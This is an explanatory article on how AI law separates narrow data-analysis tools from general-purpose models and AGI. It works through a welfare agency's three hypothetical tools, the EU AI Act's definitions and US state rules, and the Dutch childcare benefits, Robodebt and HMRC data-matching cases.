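# Narrow data-analysis AI and artificial general intelligence in AI regulation

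## Narrow tools, general-purpose models and general intelligence

Narrow AI, also called task-specific AI, is software that developers build and test for one defined task, such as scoring insurance claims or predicting demand for electricity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. Lawmakers and commentators often want light rules for AI that cleans, sorts and analyses data for a set purpose. They want strict rules, or a ban, for systems that could do many kinds of work and might carry out the research that produces better AI (recursive self-improvement). Much of today's AI belongs to neither group. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks competently, and companies build them into many products, including ones for data analysis.

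The choice of words matters legally because a statute's definitions determine who must obey it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, several of which people use interchangeably. Courts in many countries give legal terms their ordinary meaning, so a judge may understand "frontier AI" differently from specialists.

### Three tools in a welfare agency

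Suppose a welfare agency holds two million claim records. Some people appear twice because a clerk retyped a form, and a small share of the claims are fraudulent. The agency has three data-analysis tools, meaning software that cleans, matches, sorts or summarises data, or makes predictions from it.

The deduplication script is forty lines of code that a programmer wrote by hand, with no rules learned from data. When two records share an identity number, a date of birth and a claim period, the script keeps the older record and deletes the newer one. It cannot do any other task. On a table of hospital appointments, it would stop with an error or, if the column names happened to match, delete appointments by the same rule. It can still do harm. If a clerk typed one twin's identity number into the other twin's record for the same claim period, the script would delete a valid claim. Statutes differ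 on whether a script like this counts as AI.

The fraud-scoring model is built by supervised learning, which means training on labelled examples. For each past claim, the agency has a list of inputs x (declared income, household size, changes of address) and a label y, which is 1 if investigators found fraud and 0 if they did not. The model is a function f with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to bring f(x) as close as possible to y across the past claims. The agency can then enter a new claim and get a score between 0 and 1. To check the model, analysts keep some old claims out of the training data and compare the model's scores for those claims with what investigators found. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, write that developers of almost all task-specific AI start from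 a task, express it as training data with known answers, and hope that a system which reproduces those answers will also get new cases right.

This model cannot translate a letter or remove a duplicate, and it cannot reliably score applications for a different benefit. Wang and colleagues note that a new task usually requires rebuilding such a model from scratch. Officials can still use the score for something far from its purpose, such as deciding whose payments to suspend. The labels record only what investigators found, so undetected fraud is labelled as honest, and a neighbourhood that investigators visited often may look worse than one they ignored. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argued in 2023 that the efficiency a fraud-detection algorithm brings is in no way comparable to the harm of a wrongful accusation.

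The data agent is a general-purpose AI model with other software attached. The company that made the model used self-supervised training, which meant hiding words in an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights until the model could fill them in. Nobody has to label the text, because the hidden word is the right answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the number of examples used in this first stage, called pre-training, in the billions or trillions. A model that can fill gaps in tax manuals, novels and computer code has built internal representations of how words relate, and these turn out to be useful for tasks it was not trained on. In a second stage, post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good outputs.

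An official tells the data agent, in ordinary English, to clean the claim records, look for signs of fraud and write a report. The agent opens the files, writes and runs its own analysis code, corrects the code when it fails and drafts the report. It may write something very like the deduplication script, and it could also train a fraud-scoring model. The agent can also do work outside this task, such as drafting appeal letters, translating them into Polish, summarising a court ruling or searching the agency's payment system for security holes. It keeps all of these abilities even when the official gives it a narrow task.

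Agents of this kind are now strong. Bengio and colleagues report a 2025 estimate that the complexity of software tasks AI agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. In July 2025, general-purpose models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Models have improved since.

### Models and systems

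AI laws sometimes attach duties to a model and sometimes to a system. Bengio and colleagues define a model as a program that processes inputs to predict, classify or generate something. A system combines one or more models with other components that make them usable. Their example of a model is GPT-5, which handles text, images and audio, while their example of a system is ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. In an agent, the added software is called scaffolding, and it lets the model plan, keep notes and operate other programs.

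The deduplication script contains no model. The fraud-scoring tool consists of a model and a screen that lists claims in order of score. The boundary between model and system matters little for such tools because the developer and customer usually work closely together. It matters a lot for the data agent, because one company trained the model, perhaps in another country, a second company added the file access and the code runner, and the agency wrote the instructions. The same model may also run inside an app that writes children's stories.

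A general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose after it is specialised for one task, at least under the definitions researchers use. Wang and colleagues hold that this is true of a model fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset) for a prediction task. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) likewise counts a system as general-purpose if it runs on a specialised model derived from a general-purpose one. So if the agency fine-tuned a language model to produce only fraud scores, its single-purpose tool would still contain a general-purpose model.

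### From narrow AI to superintelligence

Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as models and systems designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results, classifying animal species or playing chess. The contrasting class is general-purpose AI. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so a frontier model of 2023 is unremarkable in 2026. Laws usually identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Compute is a proxy for danger, which is hard to measure.

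AGI would also be general-purpose AI, but far more capable than that class requires. Bengio and colleagues call AGI hypothetical and define it as AI that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". General-purpose AI is a much weaker standard, but the shared word "general" invites confusion. The previous edition of the safety report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warns against confusing the two and adds that several models of its day already met the criteria for general-purpose AI. A law on general-purpose models therefore applies to products on sale, whatever legislators think about AGI.

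Superintelligence is AI that exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though some bills define it more broadly. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building it, describes systems that might run hundreds of times faster than people and could replace whole companies or nations. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played at a superhuman level but could do nothing else, so it was a superhuman narrow system rather than a superintelligence.

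The term "data-analysis tool" describes what software does, regardless of how it was built, so it doesn't correspond to any one of these categories. All three of the agency's tools are data-analysis tools, but the fraud-scoring model is narrow AI, the data agent runs on a general-purpose model, and the deduplication script may not be AI at all. A legal exemption for data analysis would therefore cover the data agent, while an exemption for narrow AI would not.

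### Generality, capability and autonomy

When people call an AI system "advanced", they may mean any of three properties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes generality as the ability to work across different contexts and tasks. Capability is how well a system does those tasks, and autonomy is how far it works without human involvement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a well-known grading scheme, also separates the three. *Keep the Future Human* defines AGI as having all three at or above the level of the most capable humans, though a system can easily be high on one and low on another.

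*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) shows that a more autonomous system is not always more general. It grades real products from 0 to 5 on several scales. AlphaGo gets a 3 for autonomy, since it chose its moves without oversight, and a 1 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of the chatbot, gets a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that could operate a browser and other tools, gets a 3 on both. Waymo's self-driving car, which can only drive, gets a 4 for autonomy, the highest of the four. The grades are judgements, and the language models are now old, but no sensible regrading would rank ChatGPT-3.5 above the car for autonomy or below it for generality.

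The agency can also choose how much autonomy to give an agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An official acting as operator asks the data agent for help with a piece of code, while an official acting as observer can leave an agent running the same model to work through the records overnight and have a report ready in the morning. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework from inside a large enterprise, turns the idea into a review procedure. Staff first assess what an agent can do and then decide how much autonomy to allow it, taking a high capability grade into account but not treating it as decisive.

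Weak software can run entirely without supervision. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator and works through sums in the background all day. The deduplication script similarly starts at two in the morning, when the office is empty. It is more autonomous than a data agent that has to ask before every step, so a rule triggered only by autonomy would cover the script but not the agent.

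A system's access to the world matters as well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade this separately, as efficacy, and stress that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. A data agent that works on a copy of the claim records can spoil a report, but if it has permission to change the live payments database, it can cut off somebody's income.

### How policy moved, and the question it left

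For years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI policy was mostly about tools like the fraud-scoring model. Wang and colleagues trace the regulatory toolkit to systems used in employment, credit, housing and public benefits. In each field, the software helped someone make decisions about people, so similar complaints arose about discrimination and unexplained decisions, and regulators could answer them with general principles. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, called for notice, explanation and protection from algorithmic bias in automated decisions in any field. Many people also assumed that all existing AI was narrow. As late as April 2023, Chatham House wrote that AI had only imitated "narrow facets of human intelligence in certain narrow tasks", a description far too limited for the models of 2026.

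ChatGPT shifted attention to the models themselves. The UK built its AI Safety Summit of November 2023 around "frontier AI", and the EU made "general-purpose AI" a cornerstone of its AI Act, as the Institute for Law & AI records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Some legislators kept a single definition for all AI, so their bills cover systems that the provisions don't suit. Wang and colleagues point to New Mexico's HB 60, a bill that requires disclosure of who owns the datasets behind an AI system and which factors in the data produced its outputs. The agency could easily disclose this for its fraud-scoring model, but the requirement makes little sense for a model trained on text from across the internet. New York's A6453-B has the opposite problem, because its definition is broad enough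 to cover any predictive tool, but its provisions on the theft of model weights are plainly meant for generative models.

Whether the deduplication script, the fraud-scoring model and the data agent should face the same rules depends largely on what triggers a duty. A use-based rule applies according to what people do with a system, such as deciding on benefits. Under such a rule, the same duties apply to the fraud-scoring model and the data agent if both produce a list of suspects, and they may also apply to the script if deleting a record stops a payment. A model-based rule applies according to the model's properties, whatever its use. Only the data agent could trigger such a rule, and it would do so even if the agency used it just to correct misspelt street names.

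The two kinds of rule address different risks. The *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges that narrow AI can pose significant risks in fields such as medicine, advertising and banking, and a person who wrongly loses a benefit has the same complaint whichever kind of tool caused the error. Model-based rules mainly address what a very capable and general system might do in any setting. The most extreme concern is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably correct, stop or oversee the system, which nobody expects of a fraud-scoring tool.

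## When data processing counts as AI in law

A rule about AI, whether use-based or model-based, applies only to software that meets the statute's definition. The EU's AI Act defines AI mainly by how developers built the tool. Several US laws define it instead by what the tool does to people, then exempt everyday software such as spreadsheets by name. The deduplication script, which can wrongly end a twin's benefit, is classified differently under the two approaches.

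### The EU definition

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an "AI system", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide that definition into seven elements. The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give authoritative interpretations of the Act.

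The system must be machine-based, which is true of all software. It must have at least a little autonomy. The Commission excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand, so a system that needs someone to type in its inputs still qualifies if it then produces the output by itself. Adaptiveness, or continuing to learn while in use, is optional, because under the Act a system "may exhibit" it. The system must have explicit or implicit objectives, such as minimizing a measure of error. It must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Those outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment, which includes flows of data.

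Most of the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system does little to separate AI from other software. A payroll program is machine-based, runs without help, has an objective and produces a figure that changes someone's bank balance. The requirement that a system infer is the only part of the definition that could exclude it. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, calls the capability to infer "a key characteristic" of AI systems. It contrasts them with simpler traditional software and excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". Under the recital, inference goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling".

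The Act's phrase is "infers […] how to generate outputs", which the Commission takes to refer to the building phase, before anyone uses the system. The test is therefore whether the developers used AI techniques to arrive at the procedure, not whether the program infers its output from its input, which in ordinary speech could be said of any program. Recital 12 names two families of these techniques. Machine learning derives the procedure from data, as with the agency's fraud-scoring model, and the Commission gives fraud detection systems trained on labelled transactions as an example of AI. In logic- and knowledge-based approaches, people encode facts and rules, and the software combines them to reach conclusions. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis worked like this, applying the encoded knowledge of many doctors to one patient's symptoms.

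Expert systems are hard to classify because people wrote their rules. The law-firm blog Data Protection Report finds an apparent contradiction in a recital that excludes human-defined rules but includes expert systems. One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish executing a rule from reasoning with it. A payroll program applies each rule where the programmer put it, while an expert system selects which rules to combine and may reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down. But this difference is a matter of degree, since a program with a thousand nested conditions can be harder to predict than a small expert system.

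### The Commission's four exclusions

The Commission describes four groups of systems that fall, or may fall, outside the definition, even though some of them infer "in a narrow manner". Its general reason is that they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously.

Mathematical optimisation means finding the values that make some quantity as large or as small as possible. The Commission excludes systems that improve optimisation, or that speed up or approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". In one of its examples, weather forecasters train a machine learning model to approximate cloud formation, which takes a lot of computing to simulate, and feed the result into the established physics model. In another, a satellite operator uses machine learning to predict network traffic so that it can share out power and bandwidth. The Commission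 concedes that such models can infer, but it excludes these systems because they don't "transcend" basic data processing. It adds that many years of established use could be a sign of this, and that the systems' automatic adjustments improve computational performance without changing a decision-making model.

Basic data processing covers software that follows fixed instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of its lifecycle. The Commission's example is a database query for all customers who bought a certain product last month. The category also includes ordinary spreadsheets and software that only describes data, tests hypotheses or draws charts. A sales dashboard can show totals, regional averages and trends over time without being AI, because it does not recommend which products to promote.

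Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when the exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses the minimax method. It looks ahead through possible moves, assumes that the opponent will always make the strongest reply, and scores the resulting positions with a formula that a programmer wrote. It has not learned from past games. The Commission excludes it because it applies predefined rules and may adapt less well than a system that learns from experience. Data Protection Report questions whether that is enough to exclude it, since other rule-based systems count as AI.

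A simple prediction system is one whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. For example, an analyst might forecast a share price by always predicting its historical average, as a baseline for judging more advanced models. Another example is predicting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. The Commission accepts that such a system may technically rely on machine learning but still excludes it from the legal definition of AI "due to its performance".

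### Long use and modest performance as reasons

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights organisation, attacked this reasoning almost at once. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) calls the argument from long use "bizarre", since a technique's age should be irrelevant, and treats the argument from performance as no better. ICCL's stronger objection is legal. Under Recital 12, learning, reasoning or modelling takes a system beyond basic data processing, and ICCL argues that any one of the three is enough. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that optimisation models can infer and yet remain basic data processing. Shrishak (2025), a senior fellow of ICCL, makes the same case at more length in *EU's AI Act*, and adds that it is circular to exclude spreadsheets without AI features because they are not AI. Data Protection Report,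 which has no connection with ICCL, also criticises the examples for lacking "an obvious underlying logic". The text adopted in July 2025 kept the passages that ICCL had criticised in February.

A tool's age and accuracy are poor guides to the harm it can do. For example, a tool that gives every claimant the average past fraud rate of their postcode only computes averages, and it predicts badly. It would put an honest family under suspicion for living on a street that investigators often visited, whereas a better model might clear them. Yet on the Commission's reasoning, the cruder tool has the stronger claim to exemption. The Commission's own examples of simple prediction, however, are share prices, temperatures, shop sales and support desk response times, none of which involves a decision about a person.

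The best reply to the critics is that an average is itself a linear regression with no inputs, since the mean of past values y₁ to yₙ is the single number m that minimises the sum of squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − m)². If fitting a number to data always counted as learning, software that reports the average temperature in July would be an AI system, and the recital's contrast with simpler traditional software would mean very little. So the Commission had to exclude some methods that learn from data, and simplicity is a reasonable, if vague, criterion. Long use has some merit as a criterion too. Data Protection Report suggests that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand, though the Commission mentions long use only as a possible indication. The law firm Linklaters is less critical of the Commission's document as a whole and thinks it gives some assurance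 that the Act does not target many traditional kinds of computing.

This reply is persuasive for thermometers and share-price baselines, but much less so for decisions about people. The Act lists credit scoring and decisions on public benefits as high-risk uses, and Data Protection Report notes that financial firms commonly use regression for consumer credit scoring and underwriting life and health insurance. If a long history were enough to exempt a technique, the Act would miss many of the systems its drafters wrote the list to cover.

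### One equation, several legal results

Logistic regression is the hardest case for the guidelines. It turns a set of inputs x₁ to xₖ into a probability p in two steps:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The b values are weights. In training, a computer finds the weights that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Suppose the agency's fraud-scoring model has this form and only one input, the number of times a claimant changed address last year, and that training gives b₀ = −4 and b₁ = 0.8. A claimant who didn't move gets a z of −4 and a fraud probability of about 2%. A claimant who moved three times gets a z of −1.6 and a probability of about 17%.

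A satellite operator could use the same equation to predict from the number of users whether a channel will overload, and a bank could use it to predict from missed payments whether a borrower will default. The mathematics and the training are identical in all three cases.

The Commission's sentence on regression allows two readings. Data Protection Report thinks it suggests that regression itself could fall outside the Act, even in credit scoring, and expects the financial industry to welcome that. ICCL thinks the sentence excludes regression only when it is used to optimise something, because the Commission distinguishes adjustments that make a system run better from adjustments to a decision-making model. The welfare agency builds a decision-making model when it fits weights to past fraud findings, so its tool is AI on ICCL's reading.

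ICCL has the better argument. The fraud-scoring model learned from labelled examples, which is how the Commission describes supervised learning, and the Commission includes fraud detection among its examples of such systems. A national regulator or a court could still decide otherwise.

Once a tool counts as AI, its purpose determines how strict the rules are. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, treat AI as high-risk if it scores people for consumer loans or flags benefit applications for possible fraud. They make an exception for AI whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud in credit applications. The same equation could therefore be outside the Act in the satellite network, AI but not high-risk when a bank uses it to detect fraud, and high-risk when it is used to assess loan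 or benefit applications. Duties can reasonably vary with use, but it is stranger for use to decide whether something is AI at all, because Article 3(1) describes how a system works, and the Commission itself distinguishes a system's internal objectives from its intended purpose.

A small change to the fraud-scoring model shows the opposite problem. Officials could replace the fitted weights with their own, giving one point for each change of address and two for a missing document, and investigate anyone with more than three points. This scorecard would still add up weighted inputs and affect claimants in the same way. But people defined all of its rules, so it probably isn't AI, unless a court regards it as a very simple expert system. Elsewhere in its draft on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2026) accepts that not every automated decision-making system falls within the Act.

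Data Protection Report sensibly advises companies to consider how they use a tool before considering its technology. If the Act prohibits a practice, arguing that the tool is not AI is a risky defence, because fines can reach 7% of worldwide annual turnover. If the use is neither prohibited nor high-risk and needs no disclosure to users, the argument is usually pointless. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

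### American lists of exempt tools

New York City, California and Colorado regulate software that makes or influences important decisions about people, and all three exempt spreadsheets, databases and calculators in some form. The conditions on these exemptions matter more than which tools are listed.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring and promotion tools for bias. As American Legal Publishing reproduced the city's code in late 2024, the law covers any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces discretionary employment decisions. Because the definition names statistical modelling, a regression can be covered whether or not it counts as AI. The law exempts tools that neither support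 such decisions nor materially affect people, including junk email filters, firewalls, calculators, spreadsheets and databases. The grammar favours reading these as examples of tools that normally have no part in a decision. On that reading, a spreadsheet that ranks applicants would lose the exemption.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to define "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence." In its notice of the final rule, NYC DCWP (2023) reported that it had expanded the definition in response to public comments. According to the legal blog Byte Back, an earlier draft covered only techniques whose inputs and parameters developers refine with training and testing data or by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting a model to one part of the data and checking it on the rest. Under that draft, an employer could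 have fitted a regression to all its past hiring records, never tested it, and argued that the law did not apply. The final rule removed the refinement requirement. After two postponements, the city set 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) first drafted a much wider rule than the one it adopted. Under its March 2024 draft, a business that used spreadsheet formulas to determine which employees to dismiss was using automated decision-making technology (CPPA, 2024). The formal proposal later that year also covered an example closer to the fraud-scoring model. As the National Law Review describes it, a company runs a regression in a spreadsheet to find out what its best managers have in common, then uses the result to decide which junior employees to promote.

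The final rules contain neither example. They cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making, meaning that a business acts on the output without human involvement. According to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The agency also deleted its definition of artificial intelligence because the rules no longer used the term. Spreadsheets, databases, calculators and similar tools are exempt only "provided that they do not replace human decisionmaking".

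One commenter argued that this proviso defeated the purpose of the list, and that a company basing a decision solely on a calculator might be unwise but should be out of scope. CPPA disagreed in its *FSOR Appendix B*, because without the proviso a business could avoid the rules by moving a decision into one of the listed tools. Other commenters objected that the narrower definition would let companies avoid the rules by adding a token human reviewer, as they said businesses had already done in New York. The agency replied that a reviewer who does not really analyse the output fails its test. According to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the rules took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

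Colorado's AI Act of 2024 never took effect. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state moved the start date from February to June 2026, a federal lawsuit followed, and the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce the act while a replacement was pending. *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

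Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, regulates "automated decision-making technology", which it defines without mentioning AI. The term covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The law imposes duties when the output materially influences a decision in fields such as lending, employment, insurance or public benefits. Adding a human reviewer therefore doesn't take a tool outside Colorado's law, although a properly engaged reviewer does take it outside California's rules.

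Colorado's act exempts databases and calculators unconditionally, but it exempts spreadsheets only if a person has to do the analysis and the spreadsheet contains no machine learning, foundation model or large language model. The act does not define machine learning, so its treatment of a regression run in a spreadsheet is unclear, as it is in Europe. The act also exempts data-processing functions that neither generate a prediction or inference about a consumer nor materially influence a consequential decision. A logistic regression that scores loan applicants clearly does both. One that looks for fraud may fall outside the act, which does not count activities relating to fraud prevention as consequential decisions. The European Commission's draft, by contrast, would classify a tool that flags benefit claims for fraud as high-risk.

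### The deduplication script

The welfare agency's script meets most of the EU definition. It runs on a machine, starts at two in the morning without anyone present, has an explicit objective, and changes a database by deciding which record to delete. But it does not infer, because it only applies a test for duplicates that a programmer fixed in advance. This is close to the Commission's example of filtering a customer database. The script therefore falls outside the AI Act even when it deletes a valid claim, and the twin would have to rely on other law.

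Modest improvements could bring the agency's deduplication script under the Act. Clerks mistype identity numbers, so the agency might want to catch near matches. If it trained a model on pairs of records that clerks had already marked as duplicates or not, the tool would be AI because it used supervised learning. If experienced clerks instead chose points for each matching field and a total that triggers deletion, the answer would be less certain. The Commission lists "matching" among the operations that knowledge-based systems use to reason, but the better view is that adding up points is a fixed human rule. The Act would cover the trained version but not the original script, even though the trained version would probably make fewer mistakes.

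California's rules would not cover the script in the welfare office, because they bind businesses and do not list public benefits among the significant decisions. They might cover a company that used the script on job applications, if it deleted a valid application without anyone checking. Colorado's act does list public benefits, and its duties fall on those doing business in the state, which would include a private contractor running the script there. If the script only gives a clerk a list of possible duplicates to check, the act exempts it as organising information for human review. If a deletion automatically stops a payment, the contractor could still argue that removing duplicates is one of the "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" that do not count as material influence. That description fits most deletions, but it is a poor fit for the deletion of the twin's record because the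 twin has lost access to a benefit.

The European answer also depends on who wrote the forty lines. Recital 12 excludes rules defined *solely* by natural persons. If an official asks the data agent to remove duplicates, it may write an identical script, but then the exclusion does not fit. The sensible reading is that the data agent is the AI system and the script is one of its outputs, which does no inferring when it runs. However, the Commission looks for inference in the building phase, and an AI system built this script.

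## Rules for data-analysis tools that affect people

The harm a narrow data-analysis tool does to claimants depends on what officials do with its output and on how many people they apply it to. Governments in the Netherlands and Australia ruined thousands of families' finances with the help of such tools, and the Australian tool did little more than match records and do simple division. Narrow tools otherwise seem to pose little danger, except for a few specialised scientific models that could help someone make a weapon. A fraud-scoring model will never write malware or help to design its successor, and developers can test it more thoroughly than a general-purpose model because they know what it is for.

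### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits department of the Dutch tax administration used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits its staff should check by hand. The childcare benefit helps parents pay for registered childcare. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, put the number of households receiving it at about 583,000 in 2020. The department pays the benefit in advance, based on the income and childcare hours that parents report, and can later demand the money back.

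*Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the Dutch finance ministry to parliament, explains how the model worked. Like the welfare agency's fraud-scoring model, it learned from labelled examples, in this case thousands of past applications that staff had found correct or incorrect. Its indicators included income, debts to the department, and the distance between home and nursery. The indicators that best separated correct from incorrect applications got the most weight. Each month the model gave every pending application a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The department then took as many of the highest-scoring applications as its staff had time for. The designers meant the model to find errors of any kind, not only fraud.

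One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. According to the ministry, the department included it partly because of a recent fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because staff had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. The department dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019, because it no longer predicted much. In July 2020 the data protection authority ruled that its use had been unlawful and discriminatory. A later analysis found that another indicator, linked to the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. Single parents, families on less than €20,000 a year and people without Dutch nationality were all over-represented among applicants with the highest scores. The ministry said this was partly because poorer families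 receive larger benefits, but it could not rule out bias.

Correct applications could also end up in the training data labelled as incorrect. When staff suspected an error, they asked the parent for documents. If the documents never came, or the department failed to record them properly, it could cut a benefit that had been correct. The department then added the applications it had handled to the training data. Suppose staff write to 100 parents, 20 of whom have made a real mistake. If half of the other 80 fail to send everything and have their benefits cut, another 40 applications go into the training data as incorrect. The recorded error rate is then 60%, three times the true rate, and the model will treat traits common among people who struggle with official letters as signs of risk.

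Those numbers are invented, but the department's records make the problem plausible. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the department's own study of what happened to people after the model selected them, reports that staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. That rate doesn't establish that the model was accurate, because a reduced benefit is weak evidence of a real mistake. In the study's sample of 600 childcare applications that the model had selected, staff had requested documents in 448 cases and received no reply, or an incomplete one, in 221. They sent a reminder in only 71 of the 221. The researchers chose the sample to cover every type of outcome, so these figures don't give an overall rate.

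A wrong selection alone would have meant a delay and some paperwork, but the department applied the law so strictly that it became ruinous. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers 90% of that (€10,800), and the parents must pay the remaining €1,200 but have proof of paying only €700. Under a proportionate rule, the department would accept costs of €11,500, recalculate the benefit as €10,350 and reclaim €450. Under its all-or-nothing practice, the family had not met the conditions and owed the full €10,800, 24 times as much.

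The model selected almost 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people. About 26,000 of the applications were for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. By the end of 2025 the state had paid parents over €1.7 billion in compensation, an average of about €40,400 each, which implies around 42,000 recognised victims. The model had selected only about 5,500 of them. Most victims therefore came to the department's attention in other ways, such as through investigations of whole childcare agencies, so accounts that attribute the entire scandal to an algorithm are wrong.

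A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the department had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. A second inquiry examined the model more closely and reported in 2024. According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, it found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use led to unequal treatment and stigma. It also criticised the department for confusing a risk of error with a risk of fraud. The department's study found no sign that staff treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected by other checks. Two outside professors reviewed the study, but one of its two comparison groups turned out to be unsuitable. Even if this finding is right, the model still helped determine who was checked, and everyone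 who was checked was treated harshly.

People also made every decision on the selected applications. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, they did not know an application's score or why it had been selected, so they could not tell that the model was selecting the wrong families.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and involved no machine learning. People on unemployment and similar benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, usually for a whole year. A computer compared the two sets of records and, where they differed, the benefits agency asked the person to explain. If they didn't reply, or could no longer find old payslips, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the period of employment and treated the average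 as what the person had actually earned each fortnight.

Suppose someone works for the first half of the year and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in all. They lose the job, truthfully report no earnings for the next 13 fortnights, and receive a benefit of A$550 each time. The employer's record gives A$26,000 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, this is A$1,000 a fortnight, including the ones in which the person had no work. Under a simplified income test, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150:

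reduction per fortnight = 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425

alleged debt = 13 × 425 = A$5,525

The person owes nothing. The mistake was to treat an average as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Averaging gives the right answer only when someone earns the same amount every fortnight, and people with steady pay all year seldom need unemployment benefit. Tests of the software would not have found a fault, because it did the division correctly.

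Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before, but they had investigated cases individually, about 20,000 a year. Automation let the agency start as many as 20,000 cases in a week, and claimants had to prove that they did not owe the money. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the state had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In July 2023 a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging would need a change in the law. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

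### A British data match in 2025

The UK's tax authority, HMRC, made a related mistake in 2025. Parents who move abroad usually lose their child benefit, so HMRC compared its list of claimants with the Home Office's records of international travel. Ministers expected the project to save £350 million over five years. HMRC stopped paying about 23,500 families because the records showed that the claimant had left the country and not come back, and it asked them to prove that they still lived in the UK.

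The travel records were incomplete. A family from Belfast could fly out of the local airport, return through Dublin and drive home across a border with no passport checks. Other parents had booked flights that they never took. Because emigration is rare, even a small share of missing returns can mean that many of the families flagged never moved. Suppose one in 200 families who fly abroad has emigrated, and the records miss one in 200 returns. Among 20,000 travelling families, 100 have emigrated and about another 100 have come home without being recorded, so half of the letters go to people who never moved. HMRC had also dropped an earlier check against payroll records, which would have shown that many of the parents were still working in Britain. After press reports in the autumn, it apologised, restored the payroll check and gave families a month to reply before it stopped their payments.

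### The Annex III list

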